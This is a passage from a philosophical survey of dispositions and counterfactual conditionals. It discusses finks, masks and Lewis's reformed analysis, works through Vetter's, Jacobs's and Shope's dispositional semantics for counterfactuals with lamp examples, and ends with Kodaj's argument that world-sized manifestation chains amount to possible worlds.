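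| The wire stays broken, but a prankster hears the click and switches on a coil whose electric field makes the bulb glow (mimic) | No | Yes |

The last column follows from Lewis's ranking of worlds, because the closest worlds where the owner presses the switch contain the same sensor or prankster. The middle column follows if we judge the lamp by its internal condition, as Lewis judged the glass.

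A defender of the simple analysis may want to add "under normal conditions" or "other things being equal". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* gives two reasons to doubt that this helps. First, masks and Martin's reverse cycle can both occur under normal conditions. People routinely pack valuable glass, and George Molnar pointed out that devices like Martin's are called fuses. Second, if the added words cover whatever might prevent a breakage, the analysis may amount only to the claim that the glass would break unless it didn't. Martin similarly objected that what has to stay equal is most naturally the glass's dispositions, which makes the analysis circular.

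### Lewis's repair

Martin concluded that dispositions are irreducible, and that every property has both a qualitative and a dispositional side. Lewis thought this an overreaction and looked for a more complicated conditional. His starting point was that a disposition has a causal basis, which is a property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. For a glass this is presumably something about its molecular structure. A fink works by taking the basis away, so Lewis asked what would happen if the object kept it. Under his analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if

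- x has some intrinsic property B at t, and
- there is a later time t′ such that, if x underwent s at t and still had B up to t′, then s and x's having B would together be an "x-complete" cause of r.

An x-complete cause includes every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the effect, though it may leave out events elsewhere.

For the lamp whose wire the first sensor would cut, B is its sound wiring. If the owner pressed the switch and the wiring stayed sound long enough, the press and the wiring would together cause the bulb to light, so the lamp is disposed to light. This conditional is true even though the wiring would not stay sound if the switch were pressed, just as it can be true both that a match would light if struck and that it would not light if struck while wet.

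The word "complete" rules out lamps like the second one. If the owner pressed the switch, the sensor would join the wire, and the good bulb the lamp already has would be one cause of the light. But the joined wire would be another cause, and the lamp doesn't have a joined wire yet. Lewis also considered a simpler rule that holds the object's whole intrinsic character fixed. That rule holds too much fixed, because a glass that kept its entire intrinsic character when struck could not bend or vibrate, and so could not break.

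On Lewis's analysis, the lamp with the faulty breaker has two opposite dispositions, a finkish one to light and an ordinary one to stay dark. The breaker is part of the lamp, so the lamp contains both a basis for lighting and a basis for cutting the current first. Lewis found this result surprising but harmless. Sungho Choi disagrees, and holds that an object is not fragile at all if its own nature would remove its microstructure under a blow.

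Masks are a more serious difficulty. If struck, the packed glass would keep its molecular structure and still not break, and the third lamp would keep its wiring and stay dark. Alexander Bird made the same point in 1998 with antidotes. A poison keeps all its intrinsic properties when someone who has swallowed it takes the antidote in time.

Lewis had already considered such cases and thought that they only called for a better description of the stimulus. A poison, for example, is disposed to kill if someone takes it without its antidote. He treated mimics in a similar way, by adjusting the response. In one of his stories, the Hater of Styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish's structure helps to cause its destruction by producing the sound, so the repaired analysis alone does not stop the dish from counting as fragile. Lewis suggested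 that it isn't fragile because it isn't disposed to break by the direct and standard process that fragility requires. He didn't require a direct process for every disposition, since HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other pathogens.

These replies may settle what "poison" and "fragile" mean, but the general analysis is still in trouble. As the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues, we can set aside the word "poison" and consider the plain disposition to kill when swallowed. A substance does not seem to lose that disposition just because somebody nearby has an antidote. The current entry argues against Lewis from his own premise that duplicates are disposed alike. An unpacked duplicate of the packed glass is certainly disposed to break when struck, so by that premise the packed glass is too, yet Lewis's analysis implies that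 it isn't. He relied on the same premise in the case of the sorcerer, so he can't easily give it up here.

### Chancy glasses and concrete blocks

Even without a sorcerer, an ordinary glass can be fragile when it is false that it would break if struck. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, imagines one glass that has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when struck, and another that would survive a blow to one small strong spot. Both are fragile, but each might survive, so Hájek holds that it is false that either would break. Someone who follows Stalnaker may reply that there is a fact about what would happen, though nobody can know it. Hájek then supposes that somebody does strike one of these glasses and it survives by luck. The counterfactual now has a true antecedent and a false consequent, so it is false on everyone's view, yet the glass was still fragile. Lewis's repair fails here too, because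 the glass doesn't break and so nothing causes it to break.

One could specify the stimulus more precisely, so that "fragile" concerns, say, a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness, through air of a stated density. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, object that a sturdy concrete block might have an Achilles' heel, a corner on which a drop of exactly that kind would set off a chain reaction and break it. The block would satisfy the precise conditional without being fragile. Conversely, a delicate crystal glass might survive a drop of exactly that kind, and so be fragile without satisfying the conditional. They add that dispositions come in degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another, whereas a counterfactual in a given context is either true or not.

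They propose that an object has a disposition just in case it would give the response in a suitable proportion of cases, where each case is one specific way for the stimulus to come about. The crystal glass would break in most of the ways it could fall, and the concrete block in very few. Packing and sorcerers make no difference, because they are present in only some of the cases. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more cases.

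"More" is hard to define here. There are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and the set of cases where it breaks may have the same cardinality as the set where it doesn't, so some further measure has to weight them. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter raises another problem. If an object has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every dropping case, there may be no case in which it *would* break, so by the proposal it isn't fragile. She responds by making each case as specific as possible, so that it is a single world centred on the object at a time, with the outcome of the drop included. The object breaks in about 99 per cent of those cases.

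On Vetter's remedy, a case already includes its outcome, so saying that the glass would break in a case just means that it does break there. The counterfactual then adds nothing, leaving only a claim about the share of possibilities in which the glass breaks. Someone who took that claim as the definition of the disposition could treat dispositions and counterfactuals as two separate ways of summarising facts about worlds, with neither more basic than the other.

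### Can a better-chosen conditional save the analysis?

Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the simple analysis ever failed. According to them, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing, and in that case it would break. They treat every counterexample this way, which makes their defence more uniform than Lewis's. A drawback is that, on their view, packing a glass changes what it is disposed to do.

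Hájek partly agrees. He thinks the sorcerer's glass is fragile but not "disposed to break when struck", a technical phrase that he says doesn't capture the ordinary word "fragile". He also rejects Lewis's premise about duplicates, because a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not. The match is a good example, but it hardly shows that a live wire stops being live when someone merely fits a fuse to it.

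A more formal defence looks for the right antecedent and the right ranking of worlds. Let X be the proposition that a certain glass is fragile. In the logic of the similarity semantics, X is equivalent to A □→ B whenever three conditions hold:

1. A and X together entail B.
2. A and B together entail X.
3. X is equivalent to A □→ X.

The proof is short. If X is true, the closest A-worlds are X-worlds by the third condition, and so B-worlds by the first, which makes A □→ B true. In the other direction, if A □→ B is true, the closest A-worlds are B-worlds, and so X-worlds by the second condition, and X then follows by the third. (If there are no accessible A-worlds, both counterfactuals are true and the third condition gives X.)

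Each kind of counterexample violates one of the conditions. A packed glass can be fragile and still not break when struck, which violates the first. The chalice can fall and shatter without being fragile, which violates the second. Finks violate the third, because the test itself would add or remove the disposition.

Some choice of A, B and ranking will always meet the three conditions, so there is no general proof that a conditional analysis must fail. But for the sorcerer's glass, the ranking would have to put worlds without his spell closest even though he is actually standing there, which Lewis's standard ranking doesn't do. A shop assistant who says "it's in a box because it would break if you dropped it" may well be using a ranking of this sort, which ignores the box. But such a ranking is hard to specify without relying on facts about fragility. If the only guide is that the glass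 must stay fragile through the test, the analysis can't explain those facts.

### Which explains which?

If "disposed to light" and "would light" can differ in truth value, they don't mean the same thing, so a dispositionalist can use one to explain the other without circularity. Even a perfect equivalence would not settle which explains the other, because equivalence is symmetric. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter lists Jacobs among those who reverse the usual order and give the truth conditions of counterfactuals in terms of dispositions.

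A Humean can give up the conditional analysis without making dispositions basic, by holding that something else explains both dispositions and counterfactuals. David Armstrong held that a glass is fragile because of a categorical property, such as its molecular arrangement, together with the laws of nature. For him, a categorical property is self-contained and does not point to any further effect. Calling the glass fragile is then a convenient way of saying that, given the laws, we can infer that it will break if struck. Armstrong objected to irreducible dispositions because they would have to point to events that may never happen, such as the breaking of a glass that nobody ever strikes. His account allows for finks, since the glass has its molecular arrangement and the laws hold whether or not a sorcerer is waiting.

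The dispositionalist can ask what the categorical property is. The faulty breaker may trip because of a weak spring, but weakness is a disposition. The spring is weak because of how its atoms bond, and the bonding depends on charge, which physicists describe by what charged things do to one another. Goodman, who opposed irreducible powers, also noticed that philosophers who appeal to microscopic structure often need dispositional words to describe it. Some dispositionalists add that electrons seem to have no parts whose arrangement could underlie their charge. Neil Williams replies that an electron could still have categorical properties. Physicists learn about particles by bombarding them and watching how they react, so they would describe only dispositions whether or not the particles had categorical properties.

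The examples of wires and glasses are consistent with both views. The dispute between them is the same as the dispute over Independence. If charge is by nature a power to repel, it might ground the counterfactuals about the lamp. If it instead has some inner nature that only the laws connect with repelling, dispositions are no more basic than Lewis thought.

The counterexamples are also a problem for dispositionalists. The first and third lamps in the table are disposed to light but would not light. So a lamp's disposition alone can't make "it would light" true, even in the ordinary case where there is no sensor. Vetter says the mismatch arises because a disposition concerns one object, while the counterfactual also depends on the object's surroundings. Schrenk argues in *Hic Rhodos, hic Salta* that if an antidote can block a disposition without removing it, the disposition and its stimulus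 do not necessitate the response. He cautiously suggests that their connection to the response is more like a Newtonian force.

A dispositionalist can reply that the sensor and the mains supply have dispositions too. The dispositions of everything that could affect the bulb would then jointly make the counterfactual true, and the dispositionalist would have to specify how they combine in order to give truth conditions for counterfactuals.

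## How can dispositions supply truth conditions for counterfactuals?

A dispositionalist can combine the dispositions of the lamp and its surroundings in at least two ways. One is to find a larger object, such as the lamp together with the sensor, that has the right disposition as a whole. Another is to work forward from one state to the next, working out at each state what the dispositions present would jointly bring about.

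### The lamp and its surroundings

According to Vetter's *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, the packed glass would not break because the larger system of glass and packing lacks the disposition for the glass to break when struck, or has it only to a low degree. The relevant disposition need not belong to the grammatical subject of the counterfactual.

The same approach works for the lamp with the faulty breaker. The bulb, wiring and switch without the breaker are disposed to light when someone presses the switch, but the lamp with its breaker is not. Lewis had to give the same lamp two opposite dispositions, whereas here they belong to different systems. Someone who asks what the lamp would do is normally asking about the lamp with its breaker.

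Several systems may be relevant at once: the glass and its packing, those two plus the person holding them, or all of these plus the table and floor. The simpler version of Vetter's proposal requires their dispositions to agree.

- COUNT: p □→ q is true if and only if every system relevant in the context has a disposition with p as its stimulus and q as its manifestation.

COUNT may be too strong. Suppose a fragile glass, a stone floor and a bar of chocolate are nearby. The chocolate has no disposition for the glass to break, so if we treat it as relevant, COUNT makes it false that the glass would break if it fell on the floor. Vetter therefore offers a weaker version.

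- COUNT*: p □→ q is true if and only if every relevant system that has any disposition with p as its stimulus also has one with p as its stimulus and q as its manifestation.

COUNT* excludes the chocolate because the fall of the glass doesn't trigger anything in it. Vetter presents both versions as starting points and admits that someone still has to explain what it is for a stimulus to "consist in" p.

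The four lamps from the discussion of finks and masks are a good test. Suppose the lamp alone and the lamp with its surroundings are both relevant.

| What would happen if someone pressed the switch | Lamp alone disposed to light? | Larger system disposed to light? | Would it light? | Result under COUNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor cuts a sound wire | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sensor joins a broken wire | No | Yes | Yes | No |
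| A sensor shuts off the mains | Yes | No | No | No |
| A prankster's coil makes the bulb glow | No | Yes | Yes | No |

COUNT gives the right result when something outside the lamp would stop it from lighting, but the wrong result when something outside would make it light. COUNT* does no better. Even a lamp with a broken wire is disposed to click when someone presses its switch, so the lamp can't be ignored as the chocolate was.

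If a dispositionalist considers not just the lamp but also everything that would affect the bulb if someone pressed the switch, they are using a counterfactual to choose the system, which leads back into the circle Goodman found. They can avoid the circle by always choosing a very large system, but then they must believe that very large systems have dispositions of their own.

Chance causes a separate problem. In Hájek's example, someone strikes a fragile glass and it survives by luck, though it was disposed to break all along. If every relevant system shared that disposition, COUNT would make "if someone struck it, it would break" true even though someone did strike it and it didn't break. To avoid this, the account must require a disposition of the highest degree, one that never fails when its stimulus occurs.

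### Jacobs's chains

Jacobs develops the step-by-step approach into a formal logic, based on an unpublished system by David McCarty. The logic covers only truths about concrete objects. Informally, the antecedent and the context together pick out a complex of properties, and the counterfactual is true if that complex is a power whose every exercise would bring about what the consequent describes.

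In the formal version, a stage is a finite, consistent set of formulas, such as {p, ¬r}, where each simple letter stands for a property. A chain is an infinite sequence of stages S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each stage is a power to bring about the next. Jacobs assumes that every possible complex is a power for some further complex, so chains never end. He also requires each stage to contain everything in the previous one, so properties that change may need dates, as in "dark at noon". Every stage also contains a dummy letter that names no property, so that at least one tautology has a truth value everywhere.

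A finite stage leaves most questions open, so Jacobs defines when a formula is evaluable, meaning that it has a truth value:

- A simple letter is evaluable in a stage that contains either the letter or its negation.
- A negation is evaluable where the negated formula is, and a conjunction where both its parts are.
- φ □→ ψ is evaluable if φ is evaluable somewhere in the chain, and ψ is not evaluable at or before the first stage where φ is.

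He then defines truth in a stage, for evaluable formulas only:

- A simple letter is true in a stage that contains it.
- A conjunction is true if both parts are, and ¬φ is true if φ is not.
- To evaluate φ □→ ψ, find the first stage where φ is evaluable. If φ is true there, ψ must be true at the very next stage. If φ is not true there, the counterfactual is true.

A formula is true in a chain if it is true at some stage of that chain, and valid if it is true in every chain. A counterfactual is true without qualification if it is valid.

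Jacobs defines "necessarily φ" as ⊤ □→ φ, where ⊤ is any tautology, so what is necessary is what would be true no matter what. He defines "possibly φ" as ¬(⊤ □→ ¬φ). *Dispositionalism and the Modal Operators* gives a rival definition that doesn't use counterfactuals, on which φ is possible if something has a power for φ, and necessary if nothing has a power for ¬φ.

Let s mean that someone presses the lamp's switch at noon, b that the breaker is sound, and l that the lamp lights just afterwards. If the rest of the lamp is in order, the stage {s, b} leads to {s, b, l}, while {s, ¬b} leads to {s, ¬b, ¬l}. The stage includes the breaker as well as the wiring, so it doesn't matter where the lamp ends and its surroundings begin. If a sensor is waiting to shut off the mains, we add it to the first stage, and the next stage contains ¬l. If the wire is broken but the prankster is ready with his coil,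 we add both, and the next stage contains l. This method gives the right result for all four lamps, whereas COUNT did not.

### Do the formal clauses work?

Jacobs makes stages keep their contents to guarantee that p □→ p is true, but his rule for evaluability prevents it from being true. The rule forbids the consequent from becoming evaluable at the same stage as the antecedent, which is what happens in p □→ p. So p □→ p is never evaluable and never true. The same applies to ⊤ □→ ⊤, so not even a tautology is necessary.

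The rule also prevents ordinary counterfactuals from being true. If we delete the first stage of the chain that starts with {s, b} and continues with {s, b, l}, the rest is still an infinite sequence in which each stage is a power to bring about the next, so it is a chain too. But s, b and l are all evaluable at the first stage of this new chain, so (s ∧ b) □→ l isn't evaluable in it. Since a counterfactual has to be true in every chain, it isn't true that a sound lamp would light.

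The simplest repair is to drop the condition on the consequent. Jacobs presumably included it to keep effects from coming before their causes, which would exclude backtracking. But it also excludes harmless counterfactuals such as "if the owner had pressed the switch, the breaker would still have been sound". Without the condition, a chain can still exclude backtracking if it starts at the press and its first stage includes the actual past.

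Requiring the consequent to hold at the very next stage also causes a difficulty. If the press closes a circuit at one stage, the current heats a filament at the next, and the bulb glows at the one after that, then the lamp doesn't light at the stage right after the press, so the counterfactual is false. The definitions don't fix how long a stage lasts. It would be better to require only that the consequent hold at some later stage.

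Negation needs more extensive repair. Jacobs states, omitting the proof, that ¬φ is true in a chain if and only if φ is not. But a chain about a volcano on Mars may never settle whether anyone presses the switch (s). Neither s nor ¬s is true in that chain, because truth is defined only for evaluable formulas. "s or not s" isn't true there either, so the system doesn't validate classical logic as Jacobs intended it to. He can't fix this by lifting the restriction to evaluable formulas, because a chain that leaves l open at first and contains it later would then make both ¬l and l true. His claim holds if every chain eventually settles every simple letter, but each chain would then have to cover everything the language can describe.

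Requiring a counterfactual to be true in every chain is also too strong. The volcano chain never settles s, so no counterfactual with s as its antecedent can be evaluated in it. With even one such chain, no counterfactual about the switch would be true. The requirement should therefore cover only chains where the antecedent is true.

Finally, Jacobs's clause evaluates counterfactuals on one chain at a time, which gives wrong results when chance is involved. Suppose a tossed fair coin lands heads in some chains and tails in others. "It is possible that the coin lands heads" is the negation of a counterfactual, and it is true in the heads chains but false in the tails chains. So by the definition of validity it is not true in general, although the coin plainly could land heads. With the other repairs in place, even the inference from "the coin lands heads" to "necessarily, the coin lands heads"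 would be valid, since each chain contains no alternative to itself. The solution is to make the counterfactual's truth condition cover all the chains, and to apply any negation afterwards.

### Two schemas

These repairs lead to a simpler formulation. Kodaj (2024), in *From Dispositions to Possible Worlds*, defines a manifestation chain as a series of possible states such that the dispositions in each state collectively point to the next. A chain entails A if the claim that all its states obtain logically implies A. He then sorts the existing proposals under two schemas:

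- C1: A □→ B is true if and only if every manifestation chain that entails A also entails B.
- C2: A □→ B is true if and only if no manifestation chain entails both A and not-B.

Details aside, Kodaj attributes C1 to Jacobs and to Robert Shope, who published a similar theory in 1987, and C2 to Vetter's 2015 book *Potentiality*. Under C1, chains in which the antecedent never occurs are irrelevant, and the consequent can occur at any stage.

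The schemas differ on chains that include A but leave B open. Kodaj's example is the claim that 2 + 2 would have been 4 whatever happened. Under C1, the claim is true only if every chain entails that 2 + 2 is 4, and Kodaj finds it weird to suppose that any disposition manifests itself in the rules of arithmetic. Under C2, the claim is true if no chain entails that 2 + 2 isn't 4. The rival definitions of necessity differ in the same way, although Jacobs set mathematics aside and so needn't take a view on this example.

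But C2 can be too lenient. If no chain that includes the press settled anything about the volcano on Mars, C2 would make it true both that the volcano would erupt if someone pressed the switch and that it wouldn't. So C1 gives bad results if some chains lack detail, and C2 gives bad results if all of them do. The two schemas agree when every chain settles every question.

Shope's version, as Kodaj summarises it, includes a procedure for building chains. The procedure starts with the antecedent and adds true simple statements that are logically compatible with it. It then adds statements describing a sufficient cause of all this, based on the dispositions they mention. If there is no such cause, it starts again with a different selection. Otherwise it adds the causal consequences and continues.

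The search for a cause helps decide which facts can be kept alongside the antecedent, which is what Goodman wanted cotenability to do. The press, the sound breaker and the later darkness are logically compatible, but if the rest of the lamp and the mains are also in order, nothing present would cause the darkness, so one of these facts must be dropped. Dropping the darkness gives the right answer, but nothing so far rules out dropping the sound breaker instead and adding a fault. Shope's full theory has further conditions, which it needs here.

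### From "could" to "would"

Vetter's account in *Potentiality*, which predates COUNT, characterizes a potentiality by its manifestation alone, without the stimulus that a traditional disposition has, as Casini (2022) explains in *Barbara Vetter's Potentiality Account of Counterfactuals*. A glass has a potentiality to break, not to break if struck, so nothing in the potentiality corresponds to the antecedent of a counterfactual.

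Vetter instead uses iterated potentialities, which are potentialities to acquire further potentialities. Water can't break, but it can freeze, and ice can break, so water has an iterated potentiality to break. On this account, "If x were F, x could be G" is true if and only if x has an iterated potentiality to be G in which being F is what Vetter calls an earlier stage. For example, "If this puddle were frozen, it could break" is true because the puddle can freeze and, once frozen, can break.

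The press involves the owner, while the lighting involves the lamp. For such cases Vetter appeals to joint potentialities, which several objects have together. A key and a door, for example, may have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door. Casini notes that it isn't enough for the key to be able to open locks of a certain shape and for the door to have such a lock. If the lock is made of wax, and the key can't open wax locks, they lack the joint potentiality. A joint potentiality depends on how all the objects' individual potentialities fit together, and in the lamp example these would include the breaker's.

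All this concerns what could happen. Vetter, like Lewis, treats "would" as the dual of "could" or "might", so "the lamp would light" means that it is false that the lamp might not light. Casini (2022), in *Potentiality and Would-Counterfactuals*, infers that "If x were F, x would be G" is true if and only if x has no iterated potentiality to be not-G in which being F is an earlier stage. This condition has the same form as C2, which Kodaj derives from Vetter's account by the same duality.

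Casini tests this on a cat called Leo, assuming that all ginger cats are tabby. If Leo were ginger, he would be tabby, because no series of potentialities leads through being ginger to being non-tabby. She credits a referee with the doubt that being ginger and being tabby may not be two stages, since a cat may have a single potentiality to be ginger in a tabby way.

Casini's main complaint is that Vetter never explains what an earlier stage is. Vetter describes one potentiality bringing another with it, or a chain of potentialities, but Casini regards these as metaphors. A stage could be part of one large potentiality or a step in a process that leads from one potentiality to another. Casini suggests that having an earlier potentiality in a chain makes it possible to have a later one. She concedes that this comes close to restating what the chain was meant to explain.

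The number of stages is a problem too. Steam can turn into water, water can turn into ice, and ice can break. Vetter's condition therefore makes "if this cloud of steam turned into water, it could break" true, a result Casini rejects. Anyone who says that the context excludes such a long series would have to explain why it is too long. The account is also limited to counterfactuals that ascribe features to particular objects, so it doesn't yet cover those that begin "if it had rained".

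This account sets a demanding standard for "would", as the lamp shows. Even a working lamp has a potentiality to stay dark when someone presses its switch, since the bulb could burn out at that moment or a neighbour could cut the mains. If all such potentialities count, it is false that the lamp would light, and nearly every other ordinary counterfactual is false too. But Vetter treats these sentences as sensitive to context, and the context can require a potentiality to have a certain degree before it counts. So her account, like Jacobs's, depends on setting some possibilities aside.

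### Otto, Anna and Waldo

A general reason why C1 and C2 can't use every chain is that both would then license strengthening the antecedent, the inference from "if A, B" to "if A and C, B". If every chain that includes A includes B, then so does every chain that includes A and C. Similarly, if no chain includes A and not-B, none includes A, C and not-B. According to *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*, a set of logic notes, adding this inference to the basic logic of conditionals gives "K in disguise", where K is a simple modal logic, so the counterfactual becomes a strict conditional.

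Lewis illustrated the failure of this inference with three counterfactuals about a party. If Otto had come, it would have been lively. If Otto and Anna had come, it would have been dreary. If Waldo had come as well, it would have been lively. All three can be true together, but if every chain counts, the first implies that a party with Otto and Anna would have been lively, contrary to the second.

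Kodaj makes the same point by adapting Lewis's story of a sorcerer who protects a vase. Lewis's sorcerer is real, but Kodaj's need only be possible. Nobody is protecting Kodaj's favourite vase, and it would break if he dropped it. Yet some chain includes a sorcerer and a falling vase that doesn't break, and that chain alone makes the counterfactual false under either schema. Kodaj concludes that only chains relevant in the context should count, and that relevance depends on overall similarity to that context. He leaves out the details, and remarks that dispositionalists have said little about them too.

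Jacobs explains the party example without restricting the chains. On his view, context affects only which proposition a sentence expresses. "If Otto had come" expresses something like "if Otto had come and the guests had otherwise been the same". This antecedent excludes Anna, so "if Otto and Anna had come" doesn't strengthen it. The propositions still obey the strict logic. This resembles the defence of the strict conditional that explains the soaked match by a change of context.

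COUNT avoids the inference in another way. A match can be disposed to light when struck without being disposed to light when struck while wet, and a group of guests can be disposed to liven up when Otto arrives but not when he brings Anna. The restriction is still implicit in the idea of a disposition, because saying that a match is disposed to light when struck already sets aside unusual ways of striking it.

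### Does normalcy bring similarity back?

Jacobs gives two rules for working out which proposition a sentence expresses. The first, charity, is to choose the antecedent that makes the counterfactual more plausible. The second, normalcy, is to choose a property complex as close to actuality as possible, judged first by sameness of properties and then by similarity of causal profiles. In the example of Caesar in Korea, applying charity means supposing that he has an atom bomb or that he has catapults, depending on what the speaker goes on to say.

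The rules of charity and normalcy can conflict. If someone says that the lamp with the faulty breaker would have lit, charity favours an antecedent with a sound breaker, while normalcy favours one with the actual, faulty breaker. If charity took priority, the speaker could hardly be wrong. It seems best to apply charity only to what the actual facts leave open, such as how Caesar would be armed, and normalcy to the rest.

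Normalcy is a form of similarity, and Jacobs says that the effects of context will "mirror" Lewis's respects of similarity. But similarity plays a smaller role in Jacobs's theory than in Lewis's. Lewis compares whole histories, and has to weigh violations of law against matching facts to show that a world where Nixon's signal fails is further away than one where it gets through. For Jacobs, similarity only helps to select the starting point, which includes the button, the working wire and the armed missiles. The powers of these things determine what follows, so Jacobs doesn't have to compare a ruined world with an intact one.

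This division of labour works only if the starting point leaves out the right facts. Sameness of properties seems to favour keeping the actual fact that the bulb is dark just after noon. Limiting the antecedent to facts up to the time of the press would exclude the darkness, but the same rule would exclude the result of Morgenbesser's coin toss, which happens after the bet and which we want to keep. A dispositionalist could propose keeping a later fact if nothing in the antecedent has the power to affect it. Pressing a switch can affect a bulb, but betting on a coin normally doesn't affect how it lands. Powers would then also help select which facts to keep, but the proposal would need a threshold, because almost any event has some tiny physical influence on its surroundings.

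A harder problem is that the antecedent must also exclude every other source of interference. Even after the repairs, (s ∧ b) □→ l is false if some chain includes the press, a sound breaker and a sensor that shuts off the mains. Jacobs can add "there is no such sensor" to the antecedent, but there are also chains with sorcerers, power cuts and falling ceilings. A stage is finite, so it can't list every possible source of interference. The antecedent could include "nothing interferes", meaning nothing that would stop the lamp from lighting, but that is another counterfactual, so the account would be circular. Or it could state that the things it mentions are the only things in the surroundings. That avoids the circularity, but the statement has to cover everything near enough to affect the bulb, and for counterfactuals about the distant future it has to cover much more.

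## Do dispositional accounts need possible worlds after all?

A dispositionalist evaluating a counterfactual about a lamp needs to consider only the lamp and whatever could affect it, but some counterfactuals are about the whole universe. Kodaj uses one of these to argue that anyone who explains counterfactuals by manifestation chains already accepts things that serve the same function as possible worlds.

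### A chain as long as history

Kodaj's example is, in essence, "if Nixon had pressed the button, energy would still have been conserved throughout history". Under C1, which requires every relevant chain that entails the antecedent to entail the consequent too, the argument has five steps:

1. The counterfactual is true, since not even a president can break the laws of physics.
2. So every relevant chain that entails that Nixon presses the button also entails that energy is always conserved.
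3. At least one chain entails that he presses it. If none did, C1 would make every counterfactual with this antecedent true, including "the Moon would have turned into cheese".
4. So some chain entails both that he presses the button and that energy is always conserved.
5. Only a whole history can guarantee that energy is always conserved. The chain must therefore cover everything that happens from the beginning of the universe to its end, and entail that nothing else happens.

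A chain of this size is a complete way things could have gone, so it looks very like a possible world. C2 requires that no relevant chain entail both the antecedent and the negation of the consequent. Under C2, the argument starts instead from a false counterfactual: "if Nixon had pressed the button, energy would not always have been conserved". C2 makes this false only if some relevant chain entails both that Nixon pressed the button and that energy was always conserved.

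Step 5 is the easiest to resist. Bigelow, Ellis and Lierse claim that conservation laws are dispositions of the universe as a whole. If so, a chain might include the single fact that the universe has an unfailing disposition to conserve energy, which would imply conservation without describing what happens. But Kodaj also has examples that don't mention laws, such as that if Nixon had pressed the button, the chemical elements would have had roughly the same distribution throughout history. No single disposition seems able to guarantee that.

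Another example uses H, a complete description of a history in which Nixon presses the button. The counterfactual "if H were true, Nixon wouldn't press the button" is surely false. Under either schema, it can be false only if some chain entails H. A dispositionalist might refuse to count H as a proper antecedent, since perhaps no finite sentence can describe a whole history, but the example about the elements would remain.

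### Possibility as truth in a world-sized chain

Kodaj also argues that world-sized chains have the same logical role as worlds. In the standard semantics, P is possible if and only if P is true in some possible world. He derives a parallel claim, that P is possible if and only if some world-sized chain entails P, from three principles:

1. P is possible if and only if it is false that a contradiction would be true if P were true.
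2. If A □→ B₁ and A □→ B₂, and C follows logically from B₁ and B₂ together, then A □→ C.
3. No chain entails both a statement and its negation.

Suppose that S is possible, and let E be the claim that the universe's total energy never changes. The counterfactuals S □→ E and S □→ not-E can't both be true. If they were, then by principle 2 a contradiction would be true if S were, and so by principle 1 S would be impossible. At least one of them is therefore false. If S □→ not-E is false, Kodaj infers that some chain entails both S and E, and such a chain has to be world-sized. If S □→ E is false, he infers that some chain entails both S and not-E. That chain also has to be world-sized, since a gain of energy in one place could make up for a loss elsewhere.

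In the other direction, suppose a world-sized chain entails P. If a contradiction would be true if P were true, then under either schema only an incoherent chain could entail P. Principle 3 rules out incoherent chains, so P is possible.

If S □→ not-E is false, it follows under C2, but not under C1, that some chain entails both S and E. Under C1, a chain that entails S and leaves E open is enough to make S □→ not-E false. Kodaj could close the gap by assuming, as standard modal logic does, that whenever S is possible, either "S and E" or "S and not-E" is possible. By Principle 1, there would then be a chain that entails whichever one is possible.

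Only someone who believes in true contradictions is likely to deny the third principle. The first is more controversial. Some philosophers reject it because they think counterfactuals with impossible antecedents can be false. Others might reject it because they think what is possible could have been different. Suppose, to use Kodaj's example, that zombies (creatures physically like us but without consciousness) are impossible but might have been possible. Principle 1 then implies that a contradiction would be true if there were zombies, which Kodaj calls "a bit harsh". He suggests widening the principle to cover whatever is possible, possibly possible, and so on. World-sized chains would then match this wider kind of possibility, so rejecting the original principle for this reason wouldn't get rid of them.

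### Do the chains exist?

A dispositionalist might accept all this and say that talk of chains is only a manner of speaking. Kodaj agrees that his talk of possible states needs a paraphrase, which will differ between theories. For Vetter, "There is a possible state in which something is a dragon" could mean that some actual thing has a potentiality for there to be dragons. For Jacobs, it could mean that some actual power makes it false that, whatever happened, there would be no dragons.

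If chains are a manner of speaking, then so are the worlds that Kodaj identifies with them, and one can accept his argument without believing in either. He objects that chains could hardly enter the truth conditions of counterfactuals if they didn't exist. But those truth conditions might belong to a model rather than to an account of truthmakers. The paraphrase still has the drawback that, in the Nixon example, it requires actual things to jointly have a potentiality for a whole alternative history.

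Many dispositionalists do believe in unmanifested manifestations. A glass's fragility points to its breaking even if the glass never breaks, so there seems to be something for the fragility to point to. A common proposal is that this is a universal, the property of breaking, which can exist even if nothing has it. Giannini thinks universals can't account for merely possible individuals. Suppose one of his possible granddaughters, Dory, could become a painter, and another, Lucy, could not. A general property, such as being a granddaughter who paints, does not distinguish between them.

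For Giannini, Dory is a "mere logical existent". She exists but has no location in space or time, although her nature, unlike a number's, allows her to have one. When a power manifests, its manifestation acquires a location. This view lets powers point to particular individuals, but it requires belief in a large number of things that are nowhere. Someone who accepts such things has little reason to object to world-sized chains.

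Jacobs rejects unmanifested manifestations. He holds that an actual power makes a counterfactual true by itself, without a relation to anything else. Kodaj replies that Jacobs's semantics still uses sets of sentences, and that some of these sentences describe manifestations that never occur. The largest sets whose members are all true together in some chain would each describe a complete history, and so serve as a possible world. Kodaj suggests treating sets as the same world if they translate one another, so that the worlds aren't tied to one language.

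This reply shows that Jacobs can construct worlds, but not that he needs them as truthmakers. The sets of sentences could just be parts of a model, like his coffee cups.

### Worlds made from powers

Lorenzo Azzano and Kodaj both think that dispositionalists should welcome possible worlds. Azzano's *Dispositional Arrays* develops Vetter's suggestion that a possible world is a power for the entire universe to be a certain way. Kodaj considers dispositions of the whole universe weird, and his argument doesn't need them because he derives possible worlds from the truth conditions of counterfactuals.

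Dispositionalists who accept such worlds can use the standard logic, which logicians understand much better than dispositionalists' own systems. Logicians know, for example, whether the standard rules can prove every valid formula and whether a mechanical test can identify the valid ones. Dispositionalists have rarely asked these questions about theirs. Kodaj also thinks the proposal would explain possible worlds as patterns of manifestation that could arise from powers interacting.

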